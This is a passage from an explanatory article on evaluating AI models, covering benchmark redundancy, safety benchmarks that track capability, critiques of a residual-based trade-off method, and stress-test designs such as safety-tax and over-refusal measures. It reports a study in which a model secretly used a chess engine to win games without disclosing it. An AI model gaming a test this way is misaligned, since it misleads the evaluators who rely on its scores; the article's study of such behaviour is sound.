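Correcting for noise raises the second figure only to 0.31, so most of the fall is real. It occurs because the leaders are so close in general ability that their differences in specific skills matter more. An evaluator who rejected one of these tests because of the 0.89 would lose a useful way to tell the leaders apart.

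The leaderboard data are consistent with this. Sha and Zhao ordered the models by average score and computed ED in groups of 500. It fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. They suggest that developers of the strongest models have different training priorities. However, sorting models by average score can itself create such differences, because if two models have the same average, the one that scores lower on one test must score higher on another.

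The correlation is also very imprecise with only a handful of leading models. With five models, two unrelated tests will show a correlation stronger than 0.7, positive or negative, about 19% of the time. It is usually better to include a few dozen recent models, remove the effect of general capability from their scores, and correlate the residuals. The evaluator should then check whether the leading models' residuals follow the same pattern.

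### When a redundant test is still worth running

A high correlation between a candidate and an existing test describes the models that have already taken both, and the next model may not fit the pattern. Suppose the correlation is 0.95 and the candidate's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Predictions of those scores from the existing test will then typically be off by about 3 points. But a new model might score 15 points below its prediction, perhaps because its developer neglected the skill the candidate measures. An evaluator who relied on the prediction instead of running the candidate would miss the most important result.

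*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* reports that BenchPress can't reliably predict scores for a model whose pattern of scores has no close match among earlier models. The researchers also trained a second system to estimate how reliable each prediction is. For the 20% of predictions it rated most reliable, the median error was only 1.8 points. These estimates help an evaluator decide which tests to skip, but a model with ordinary scores everywhere else could still have a weakness that only the skipped test would reveal.

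How often this happens depends on why benchmarks correlate. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so the correlations should last. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once, so a correlation could break as soon as one developer changed priorities. Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world.

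Even a highly redundant test can affect which model ranks first. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro from the leaderboard, the overall ranking barely changed (Kendall's τ of 0.95 between the old and new orders), but the top model fell to fourth.

As a compromise, the evaluator can run a small random sample of the redundant test on each new model. With 100 items, the standard error is at most 5 percentage points, which is too large to rank the leading models but small enough to detect a 15-point shortfall. If one appears, the evaluator can run the whole test.

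### Checking safety benchmarks against capability

Redundancy matters especially for safety tests, because a developer can present an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) called this practice *safetywashing* in their paper of that name, and made the first broad check of safety benchmarks against general capability. They used principal component analysis to combine 12 capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models, then computed that score's rank correlation with each safety benchmark. On every safety benchmark, a higher score meant safer behaviour.

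| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
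| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that about half the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and the researchers counted anything below 0.40 as low. They recommend reporting each new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

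They were concerned about positive correlations, since a developer can't raise a WMDP score just by making a model more capable. An evaluator looking for new information should also worry about strong negative ones. With a correlation of −0.88, capability predicts a model's WMDP score about as well as it predicts its ETHICS score. WMDP is still useful for checking whether a developer has removed dangerous knowledge from an otherwise capable model, because that model's score would differ from what its capability predicts.

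Whether a test is redundant can depend on the scoring rule alone. Calibration, for example, is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, correlated at 0.96 with accuracy, while another, the root mean square calibration error, correlated at only 0.20. They differ because the Brier score adds a term that depends on accuracy to the squared calibration error. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, and another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, where lower is better.

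Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) later extended the check to AI agents in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, testing up to 22 models on four agent-safety benchmarks. In one of these, R-Judge, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with their scores on the knowledge test MMLU. Their specificity, the share of safe records correctly identified as safe, correlated at only 0.16 with MMLU. Across the first nine models tested, the specificity correlation was 0.85, so a study of only those models would have found that specificity closely tracked MMLU scores.

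R-Judge's official score, F1, has a more basic fault. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 and beat five of the 21 models with valid results. Checking the score of such a trivial strategy is an easy precaution before computing any correlations.

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) examines the same problem in agents that operate phones, which may avoid harm only because they can't complete the task. Across eight models, general capability had a correlation of 0.91 with one measure of behaviour at safety-critical moments and 0.24 with a conditional measure of safety. This suggests that the conditional measure is less closely related to capability, but with only eight models, the true value of the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

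Safety tests that measure something other than capability may still overlap with one another. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused nine benchmarks from Ren and colleagues. Most correlated weakly with each other, but the three jailbreak tests agreed so closely that the researchers averaged them into one score. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that four agent-safety benchmarks showed almost no agreement in how they ranked 11 models. This could mean that the benchmarks measure different risks or that they are noisy. One way to find out is to compare tests that should agree. Wang and colleagues did this with AgentHarm and StrongREJECT, which both measure compliance with harmful requests, and found a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for knowledge.

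A safety test is most informative when it separates models that are equally capable. *ActBench* (2026) measures how well AI agents do ordinary work and how well they resist attacks meant to make them misbehave. Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.94 and 0.92 on ordinary work, but 0.72 and 0.05 on safety. DeepSeek's safety score was below 0.10 for 12 of the 15 kinds of misbehaviour tested, so the gap does not come from a single weakness.

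## Reading trade-offs from pairs of benchmark scores

Models of similar overall ability can have different strengths, and these differences can suggest what to test next. If a new model improves on a coding benchmark but not on a science benchmark, its developer may have traded some reasoning ability for coding ability, and another reasoning test would be worth running. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (May 2026), Adil Amin, the founder of ZEHEN Labs, turns this idea into a procedure that needs only two public scores per model.

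### From two scores to a residual

Amin collected scores on SWE-bench Verified (coding) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) for 34 models from ten developers, released between June 2024 and March 2026. Most of the scores are the developers' own figures. The two sets have a correlation of 0.72, and the best-fitting straight line is

predicted GPQA = 0.513 × SWE + 46.4

A model's residual is its actual GPQA score minus this prediction. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, came out after Amin fitted the line. It scored 87.6 on SWE-bench Verified, so the line predicts 0.513 × 87.6 + 46.4 = 91.3 on GPQA. Its actual score was 94.2, so its residual is +2.9.

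Amin reads a positive residual as a lean towards reasoning and a negative one as a lean towards coding. A model within 5 points of the line counts as balanced. A residual beyond 10 points, or a change of more than 10 between releases, calls for follow-up tests. Averaging the residuals by developer then gives a list of measurement priorities. These are the four developers for which Amin has high confidence:

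| Developer | Models averaged | Mean residual | What to measure next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4 | +5.5 | Whether coding ability survives when a smaller model learns from a larger one |
| OpenAI | 5 | +3.1 | Whether the benchmarks themselves need replacing |
| DeepSeek | 3 | +1.9 | Whether instruction following is stable, using IFEval |
| Anthropic | 7 | −6.9 | Whether reasoning holds up after releases that focus on coding |

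For the other six developers, with one or two models each, Amin mostly recommends waiting for further releases.

The procedure is also meant to predict whether a lean will last. Amin attributes a shift between model generations to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and expects it to persist. A shift within one generation may come from later training or from how much computation the model uses to answer, so it may reverse. The main example is GPT-5.4, whose residual rises from −1.8 at the standard setting to +6.0 at the highest, a shift of 7.8 points without retraining.

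### Correlation across models and trade-offs within one

Amin treats the positive correlation as evidence that coding and reasoning reinforce each other. But a correlation across models can't show what happens when a developer changes one of them. Suppose models differ in general ability with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each developer then tunes its model towards coding or towards science. Every point the tuning adds to one score comes off the other, and the tuning has a standard deviation of 3 points. The correlation between the two scores is

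(100 − 9) / (100 + 9) = 0.83

In this example, tuning that raises a model's score on one benchmark lowers its score on the other by the same amount. The correlation is still higher than Amin's because general ability varies enough across the models to hide this trade-off. Among leading models whose general ability has a standard deviation of only 2 points, the same trade-off would give a correlation of (4 − 9) / (4 + 9) = −0.38.

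The trend in Amin's data depends heavily on older and weaker models. For the 15 entries that score at least 76% on SWE-bench Verified, the correlation is 0.02, or about 0.27 after correcting one wrong score. With so few entries, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. A leading model's residual therefore measures its distance from a trend that leading models may not follow.

A falling residual doesn't show a trade-off either. From Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, the coding score rose from 80.8 to 87.6 and the science score from 91.3 to 94.2. The residual still fell, from +3.5 to +2.9, because the science score rose slightly less than the line predicts for a coding gain of that size.

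The GPT-5.4 example has a more basic problem. Amin's table lists the same coding score, 77.2, at both settings, so the shift of 7.8 points is simply the rise in the GPQA score from 84.2 to 92.0. If extra computing also raised the coding score by 4 points, the shift would be 5.7. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports both scores for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in three modes, which makes it a better test:

| Mode | SWE-bench Verified | GPQA Diamond | Residual |
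|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring | 73.6 | 72.9 | −11.3 |
| Middle | 79.4 | 89.1 | +2.0 |
| Max | 80.6 | 90.1 | +2.3 |

The residual moves by 13.6 points, from a strong lean towards coding to balanced, while both scores rise. So Amin is right that how a model is run can change its residual a lot, but the stronger modes do better at science without losing any coding ability on this test.

To find a trade-off, an evaluator has to compare versions of one model and see one score fall as another rises. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 includes some possible cases. In one, raising the model's effort setting from high to max improved its score on a financial research test from 61.4% to 63.3% but lowered its score on OpenRCA, a test of diagnosing software failures, from 27.9% to 26.4%. The drop could easily be noise, since OpenRCA has only 335 cases and its standard error is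 about 2.4 points before accounting for repeated runs. Controlled comparisons can show whether such drops are real.

### How unusual a flagged model is

The models in Amin's table typically lie 8.2 points from the line. Of the 34 models, 18 (53%) are more than 5 points away and 8 (24%) are more than 10, whereas normally distributed residuals would put 54% and 22% beyond those distances. A 5-point threshold would therefore flag the typical model, and even a 10-point threshold would flag about one in four.

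The choice of test items explains only part of this scatter. For a model that scores 80% on GPQA's 198 questions and 65% on SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, it gives the residual a standard error of about 3.0 points, which would account for roughly a seventh of the squared scatter. The rest may include real differences in what models are good at, differences in how developers ran the tests, and mistakes in the data.

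The developer averages are also uncertain. If Google's models were no different from anyone else's, an average of four residuals would have a standard error of 4.1 points, so Google's +5.5 is weak evidence that its models lean towards reasoning. Amin describes Google as leaning that way in every release, but Gemini 2.0 Flash has a residual of −12.1 in the same table. Adding it to the other four lowers the average to +2.0, whereas Amin reports +5.1 for the wider set.

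Even the direction of a lean can depend on which benchmark predicts which. If the evaluator fits the line the other way to the same 34 models, it becomes

predicted SWE = 1.02 × GPQA − 16.4

Opus 4.7's science score predicts a coding score of about 80, nearly 8 points below its actual score. Each of the model's two scores is therefore higher than the other predicts. This often happens with very strong models, because each prediction is pulled towards the average. Measuring both scores in standard deviations avoids the problem. Opus 4.7 is about 1.3 standard deviations above the average in coding and 1.2 in science, so these data show no clear imbalance between the two.

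The ceiling on GPQA causes another distortion. At a coding score of 95.5, the line predicts 95.4 on GPQA, so even a perfect score would give a residual of only +4.6, which is too small for the model to count as leaning towards reasoning.

Amin tested the line on five models released after the data cutoff, and all five fell within the 95% prediction interval. But that interval extends 16.2 points on either side of the prediction. For Opus 4.7 it runs from 75 to over 107, so only a very low score, below 75, could have counted against the method. One of the five models, GLM-5.1, has the same two scores in the table as its predecessor.

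A stricter test left out one developer at a time and predicted its models' GPQA scores from their coding scores, using a line fitted to the other developers' models. The average error was 9.2 points across the four developers with enough models. Using the other developers' mean GPQA score as the prediction for every model would give an average error of about 10.5 points. Coding scores help a little overall, but for DeepSeek the mean is more accurate, with an error of about 7 points against 10.6 for the line.

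### The wrong scores behind the largest swings

Among Amin's 23 core models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the largest lean towards coding, with a residual of −13.1. That residual is based on a GPQA score of 74.1, but Anthropic reports 89.9, averaged over ten runs, which changes the residual to +2.7. Epoch AI's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* page lists separate evaluation results of 87% on GPQA and 75% on SWE-bench Verified, which give a residual of +2.1. Neither set of scores shows a lean towards coding.

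This correction removes most of the evidence for one of the paper's main claims. Amin describes Anthropic as swinging towards coding with Sonnet 4.6 and recovering with Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.6 came out first, as Anthropic described it as "recently released" in its document for Sonnet 4.6. With the correct score, Anthropic's mean residual rises from −6.9 to −4.7, which counts as balanced under Amin's thresholds.

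Amin's account of DeepSeek fails for a similar reason. Amin reports that the company shifted from favouring reasoning to coding over four releases, with residuals falling from +11.2 to −4.7. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) shows that the first two GPQA scores in this series are results on MMLU-Pro, a different and easier test.

| Model | GPQA score Amin used | GPQA score the developer reported | Original residual | Corrected residual |
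|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 66.2 | 41.3 | +11.2 | −16.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.9 | 59.1 | +8.0 | −8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.1 | 89.9 | −13.1 | +2.7 |

The corrected residual for DeepSeek-V2.5 also uses the report's coding score of 22.6 instead of Amin's 16.8. With the corrections, DeepSeek's residuals rise over the first three releases and then fall somewhat, so they no longer show a steady move towards coding. Amin also calculates how many GPQA points each developer gains per point of coding, and finds that Google's figure (1.15) is five times DeepSeek's (0.23). Correcting DeepSeek's figure to 0.72 reduces the ratio to 1.6.

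Refitting the line to all 34 models with these corrections gives 0.72 × SWE + 32.2 and raises the correlation to 0.84, which strengthens Amin's broadest finding, that models good at one test tend to be good at the other. But correcting three other models also changes the residual of Opus 4.7 from +2.9 to −0.9, so its lean toward one test is too small to guide a choice between them.

Two correct scores for the same model can also differ. DeepSeek's tests gave GPT-4o 49.9 on GPQA and 38.8 on SWE-bench Verified, while Amin lists 53.6 and 33.2. On Amin's original line, the residual is −16.4 with one pair and −9.8 with the other. The versions of GPT-4o may differ, but an evaluator who takes scores from several sources should expect such gaps.

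### The rule for replacing a benchmark

Amin also proposes a rule for deciding when to switch benchmarks. The evaluator takes the top five models and divides the range of their scores on the old benchmark by the range on the new one. If the ratio is below 0.2, the old benchmark no longer separates the leaders. In the paper, the five best coding models span 1.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.1 on GPQA, so the ratio is 0.14 and the evaluator should switch under this rule.

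The result depends heavily on which models count as the top five. These are the spreads recomputed from the paper's own table:

| Models used | SWE spread | GPQA spread | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five best coders of all 34 | 0.9 | 9.1 | 0.10 |
| Five best coders of the 23 core models | 1.3 | 20.2 | 0.06 |
| The same five, with Sonnet 4.6 at 89.9 on GPQA | 1.3 | 9.1 | 0.14 |
| Each benchmark's own top five, all 34 models | 0.9 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
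| Five best coders, including the April releases | 7.0 | 7.3 | 0.96 |

Both published spreads come from the same five models only if Sonnet 4.6 has the score that Anthropic reported, which differs from the score in the table. The paper's appendix defines the ratio using the top five models on each benchmark. By that definition, the ratio is 0.30, which does not meet the rule's condition for switching.

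Choosing models by their coding scores makes those scores look compressed. If 34 models have normally distributed scores, the top five on one test will span about 1.0 standard deviation on average. On a second test with a correlation of 0.72 to the first, the same five will span about 1.7. The ratio of the two spreads would therefore be about 0.6 even if the tests were equally good at separating models. In Amin's data, choosing the five best models on GPQA instead makes GPQA the test with the smaller spread, at 3.0 points compared with 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

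Selection alone can't explain a ratio as low as 0.14, because the leading coding scores were close together in March. One new model, Opus 4.7, then raised the coding spread to 7.0 points and the ratio to 0.96. An evaluator who had dropped SWE-bench Verified because the scores were close would have done so just before it began separating the leaders again, though its faulty items were still a good reason to look for another benchmark.

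The rule can also favour a bad replacement, because noise widens the spread on the new test. If five equally able models each pass about half of a 30-item test, their scores will differ by about 21 points between first and fifth place by chance. Any old benchmark with a spread below about 4 points would then seem ready for replacement. Dividing each spread by its standard error before comparing them would prevent this.

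Amin gives inconsistent advice on which benchmark to switch to. Amin says the new benchmark should be independent of the old one, and suggests Humanity's Last Exam or IFEval. But for the switch after that, the recommendation is to take the first candidate whose correlation with the current benchmark exceeds 0.5, which rules out independent tests. Humanity's Last Exam has a correlation of 0.89 with GPQA across nine models, close to the level at which Sha and Zhao would call a test redundant.

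A minimum correlation may be a way to exclude tests that produce only noise. Requiring high reliability does the same without penalising a test for measuring something new.

### How the predictions have turned out

The paper ends with seven predictions, each with a condition for passing or failing. Three are due by December 2026. The first is that the top five scores on SWE-bench Verified will be within 2 points of each other while the top five on GPQA remain more than 5 points apart. It fails if the spread on SWE-bench Verified exceeds 5 points.

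The coding spread was already above that limit when the paper appeared. LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Verified* leaderboard then listed Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9%, Opus 4.7 at 87.6% and Opus 4.5 at 80.9%, a range of 13 points among the top three alone. In June, R&D World (2026) listed developers' scores of 95.5%, 95.0%, 93.9% and 88.6%, a range of 6.9 points across four models. The leaders may have bunched together again, closer to the ceiling, but it is hard to tell because OpenAI no longer reports the benchmark and others run it differently. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels it "Flawed" and bases its scores on 484 of the 500 tasks.

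The prediction that GPQA would keep separating models has failed more clearly. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page lists GPT-6 Astra first at 96.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash second at 95.3%. Three older models in Amin's table score between 93.2% and 94.3%, so the top five can't be much more than 3 points apart, and the benchmark no longer has room to separate models. The prediction could still be right about GPQA if the five models were chosen by coding score, but Amin does not specify this.

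Amin also predicts that GPQA will correlate more strongly with Humanity's Last Exam than SWE-bench Verified does, across at least ten frontier models. Anthropic's document for Sonnet 4.6 gives all three scores for six models from late 2025 and early 2026. The correlation with Humanity's Last Exam is 0.93 for GPQA and 0.35 for SWE-bench Verified. This fits the prediction, but the sample is too small and too old for the result to count as a pass, and four of the six models are Anthropic's. The sample also overlaps with the models that led Amin to make the prediction.

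The remaining December prediction is that GPQA and IFEval scores correlate above 0.6 across at least eight frontier models. Amin had IFEval scores for only four. Opus 4.6 was 0.1 points from the boundary Amin uses to detect a conflict between reasoning and instruction following, too close to classify it either way.

### Using a residual to decide where to look

Residuals are still useful for choosing a follow-up test, because the scores are often already public and the calculation takes minutes. The evaluator first needs to know how large a residual could arise by chance. If the errors on the two tests are independent, the standard error from the choice of items is

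SE(residual) = √( SE(GPQA)² + 0.513² · SE(SWE)² )

For a model with 90% on GPQA and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, the choice of items gives the residual a standard error of √(2.1² + 0.9²) = 2.3 points. Even if the line were exact, the residual would have to exceed about 4.5 points to stand out from this noise. The difference in residuals between two such models has a standard error of about 3.3 points if their errors are independent, so it would have to exceed 6.4 points. Uncertainty about the line adds more error, especially for models at the top of the range. For Opus 4.7, the choice of items contributes 1.8 points and the line 2.4, which combine to a standard error of 3.0, so its residual of +2.9 is within one standard error of zero.

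The lowest-scoring mode of DeepSeek-V4-Pro passes this check. Its residual is −11.3, with a combined standard error of about 3.7, and it is −12.1 when measured from the corrected line. Anyone planning to use that mode for scientific work would have good reason to test it further, even though its coding score is only 7 points below the strongest mode's.

The follow-up should be a different science test of suitable difficulty, since running GPQA again could only show that the model is weak on GPQA. If the model does as well as its peers on the new test, the weakness was probably specific to GPQA's questions or to how someone ran them. If it does badly again, the evaluator has found a real weakness but still doesn't know whether the developer caused it by improving something else.

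## Designing stress tests that expose trade-offs

To learn whether a gain in one ability caused a loss in another, an evaluator has to run an experiment on a single model.

### Changing one thing at a time

The basic design has four steps:

1. Choose one thing to change, such as the model's training, its effort setting, its instructions or a safeguard.
2. Choose a measure of the target capability, which the change should improve, and a measure of the capability at risk.
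3. Run the model with and without the change on the same items, keeping everything else the same.
4. For each measure, compute the average change per item and its standard error.

If the target score rises and the other falls, both by more than noise, the evaluator has found a trade-off.

The easiest way to expose a trade-off is to change a test's instructions. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that a chess game was a test of its ability. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games, won 19, drew one and never disclosed the engine. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning. Astra stopped using the engine and lost all five games. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference, although five games are too few to rule out that Astra would still use the engine up to 45% of the time. Someone who looked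 only at the win rate would have preferred the first set of games, even though it measured the engine's ability. Hoang argues that the original wording was ambiguous, so a stress test should define misconduct before counting it.

A single item can sometimes test both capabilities in a trade-off. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a set of 420 mathematics problems with added instructions about the form of the answer, such as avoiding commas or ending with an exact phrase. In one experiment, the researchers repeated the instructions to Qwen3-32B at the end of its reasoning. The share of answers that followed every instruction rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, while the share with the correct solution fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

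The 6.2-point loss is statistically significant only because both runs used the same problems. Their results have a correlation of 0.5, which reduces the standard error to 2.3 points. With different problems, the standard error would have been 3.2 points and the loss would have fallen just short of significance.

However, the experiment changed two things. Before repeating the instructions, Fu and colleagues added the word "Wait", which made the model continue reasoning, and some of the lost accuracy may come from that interruption. A better control would add "Wait" and then repeat the mathematics problem instead of the instructions.

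The loss of accuracy from repetition also varied between models. For Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, correct solutions fell from 51.9% to 30.0%, while the share of individual instructions followed rose by less than one point. Fu and colleagues describe this loss as modest, which doesn't fit this case.

### Comparing two scores with a Pareto frontier

Averaging two scores for each model hides the trade-off between them, while a Pareto comparison keeps the scores separate. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other model dominates.

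Here are four invented models, each tested on 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Average | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 55% | 75% | Yes |
| B | 75% | 75% | 75% | No, D dominates it |
| C | 58% | 92% | 75% | Yes |
| D | 80% | 78% | 79% | Yes |

A, B and C have the same average, but B is the only one every user can rule out, because D is better on both measures. The choice among A, C and D depends on what the user needs. If a model must refuse at least 90% of harmful requests, A is the only option, even though D has the best average.

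The frontier is also an estimate. D leads B by 5 points on one measure and 3 on the other, and each lead has a standard error of about 2.7 points. If the evaluator had no prior view of which model was better, the chance that D is truly ahead on both is about 84%.

Adding measures makes the Pareto frontier less selective. If all scores were unrelated random numbers, on average about two of four models would be on the frontier with two measures, and 3.7 with five. Using only the two or three measures that matter most is better.

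The same comparison works for versions of one model. Fu and colleagues continued training a small reasoning model with different limits on the length of its responses:

| Limit during training (tokens) | Followed every instruction | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.1% | 36.1% |
| 1,000 | 19.1% | 28.7% |
| 2,000 | 16.4% | 36.3% |
| 4,000 | 16.9% | 40.0% |
| 8,000 | 14.3% | 39.8% |

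Fu and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning improves mathematics and harms instruction following. The two ends of the table fit that conclusion, but the 4,000-token version gained almost 4 points in mathematics with a negligible loss in compliance. It also scored higher on both than the 8,000-token version, so a developer at 8,000 tokens could improve both scores by lowering the limit, though the differences between these two versions are within the noise.

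### Reasoning training and instruction following

Fu and colleagues also tested whether training a model to reason makes it worse at following instructions. They trained four base models on mathematics in several ways. The effect was largest for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Followed every instruction | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Imitating another model's worked solutions | 7.9% | 23.1% |
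| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with a small reward for format | 14.5% | 24.8% |

Training by imitation and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers lowered compliance by 8.3 points. The standard error is 2.2 points, so the choice of test items doesn't explain the drop, though retraining with another random seed might change its size. When training included the format reward, a small bonus for marking off the reasoning from the answer, compliance fell by 1.4 points, well within the noise, and the mathematics score still rose by 11 points. This suggests that the drop depends partly on the training recipe.

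For the other three base models, the standard training methods lowered compliance by only 0.5 to 2.1 points. Before this training, those models followed all the instructions on at most 10% of problems, so their compliance could not fall much. A stress test needs items on which both scores start well away from 0% and 100%.

Fu and colleagues also sorted the answers of four smaller models by whether each was correct and whether it followed the instructions. Answers that did both were rarer than answers that did only one, which they interpret as models sacrificing one goal for the other. But if both success rates are below 50%, this pattern appears even when the two are independent. Qwen3-0.6B solved 32.1% of the problems and followed the instructions on 27.9%. If these were independent, it would do both on 9.0% of problems, only solve the problem on 23.2% and only follow the instructions on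 18.9%. A joint rate clearly below 9.0% would be evidence of a trade-off on individual problems.

Comparing results on the same problems with and without instructions is more persuasive. Adding instructions lowered the share of correct solutions for 21 of the 23 models, by as much as 23.3 percentage points. Anyone who repeats this test should check the grading, since an automatic grader can miss a correct solution in an unusual format.

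*ReasonIF* (2025) extends the problem to the reasoning itself by giving open models instructions about its language, format or length. Even the best model complied less than 25% of the time, and compliance was lower on harder tasks. These results show a widespread weakness, but they don't show that reasoning training caused it, because the study compared tasks, not versions of the same model.

### Safety training and reasoning ability

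Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a higher-stakes trade-off in *Safety Tax*. They trained each of three open reasoning models on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. One set, DirectRefusal, had a short, fixed piece of reasoning before each refusal. The other, SafeChain, had long reasoning. The table shows the share of 1,000 harmful questions that received harmful answers, followed by accuracy on the science test GPQA.

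| Model | Before safety training | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 60.4%, 58.6% | 0.8%, 35.4% | 30.8%, 51.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 50.7%, 55.6% | 6.3%, 40.4% | 42.1%, 54.5% |
| LIMO-32B | 29.5%, 49.5% | 1.2%, 34.8% | 30.5%, 41.4% |

Reasoning training raised s1.1-32B's average score on three reasoning tests from 40.8% to 63.4%, but it also raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. Safety training with DirectRefusal then lowered the reasoning score to 32.5%, below its level before reasoning training.

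SafeChain had a milder effect on both scores, except in LIMO-32B, where it lowered GPQA accuracy by 8 points without making the model any safer.

DirectRefusal trained the models to reason briefly as well as to refuse. To separate these effects, an evaluator could train another copy on harmless questions with equally short reasoning. If that copy lost as much accuracy, the loss would come from the short reasoning rather than the refusals.

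Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, kept the DirectRefusal data and changed how the training was applied. Ordinary training can alter every weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights W and learns a small correction:

W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

LoRA trains two thin matrices of a chosen rank instead of adjusting every weight directly. For a matrix of 5,000 by 5,000 weights, full training adjusts 25 million numbers, while LoRA with rank 1 adjusts 10,000. On three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, LoRA made the models about as safe as full training did and preserved most of their reasoning ability. Models can therefore learn to refuse without the large loss that Huang and colleagues found.

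The comparison slightly favours LoRA because Xue and Mirzasoleiman evaluated ten saved versions of each LoRA model and five of each fully trained one, which gave LoRA more chances to place a version on the Pareto frontier. LoRA also stopped working when the goal was to preserve instruction following instead of reasoning. Their explanation is that a correction with more rank than refusal needs does the most harm to abilities that depend on few independent directions in the weights. An evaluator who tested only mathematics after LoRA training could miss a loss in other abilities.

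Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, give the loss a formula:

safety tax = max(reasoning score before − reasoning score after, 0)

Their method trains on safety and reasoning data together. At each step it computes the direction in which the weights should move for safety, g_s, and the direction for reasoning, g_r. If the two conflict, so that their inner product is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

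corrected g_s = g_s − (g_s · g_r / |g_r|²) · g_r

If the safety direction is g_s = (3, −1) and the reasoning direction is g_r = (0, 2), their inner product is −2 and the corrected direction is (3, 0). The model still moves towards safety, but no longer away from reasoning. Sun and colleagues report better safety with no loss of general reasoning on models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. The mathematical guarantee holds only for small steps and for the kinds of reasoning in the training data.

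Because the method includes reasoning data, its tax formula can miss a drop in performance caused by safety training. Suppose the reasoning data alone would raise a model's score by 5 points, but the combined training raises it by only 2. The formula gives a tax of zero, even though adding safety training lowered the score by 3 points. The right control is a copy trained on the reasoning data alone, the baseline Sun and colleagues use to derive the tax from a single step.

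Other responses to Huang and colleagues change the data or the training algorithm. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one that freezes the weights most important for reasoning. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) addresses the opposite danger, that training for reasoning weakens safety, and finds that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers can improve reasoning without this effect. However, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the fixes it reviews reduce the safety tax but still leave a slight loss.

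### Refusing harmful and harmless requests

Neither Huang and colleagues nor Xue and Mirzasoleiman checked whether their safer models also refused harmless requests. A model that refused everything would have had a perfect safety score. Across models tested on both HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard, refusing harmful requests had a strong negative correlation with answering harmless ones, so any stress test of a safeguard should measure both.

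The evaluator can pair each harmful request with a harmless one that uses similar words, then run the model on all the pairs with and without the safeguard. A standard measure from psychology, d′, shows whether the model has become better at telling the two apart or just stricter:

d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes 1.96. These are invented results for two safeguards:

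| | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Safeguard 1 | 95% | 33% | 2.1 |
| Safeguard 2 | 95% | 10% | 2.9 |

Both safeguards look equally good on harmful requests. But Safeguard 1 has only made the model stricter, which a developer could probably do by lowering the threshold for refusal, while Safeguard 2 has improved the model's judgement. Sun and colleagues report that their method improved safety and reduced refusals of harmless requests, the same pattern as Safeguard 2.

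### Factual accuracy and false answers

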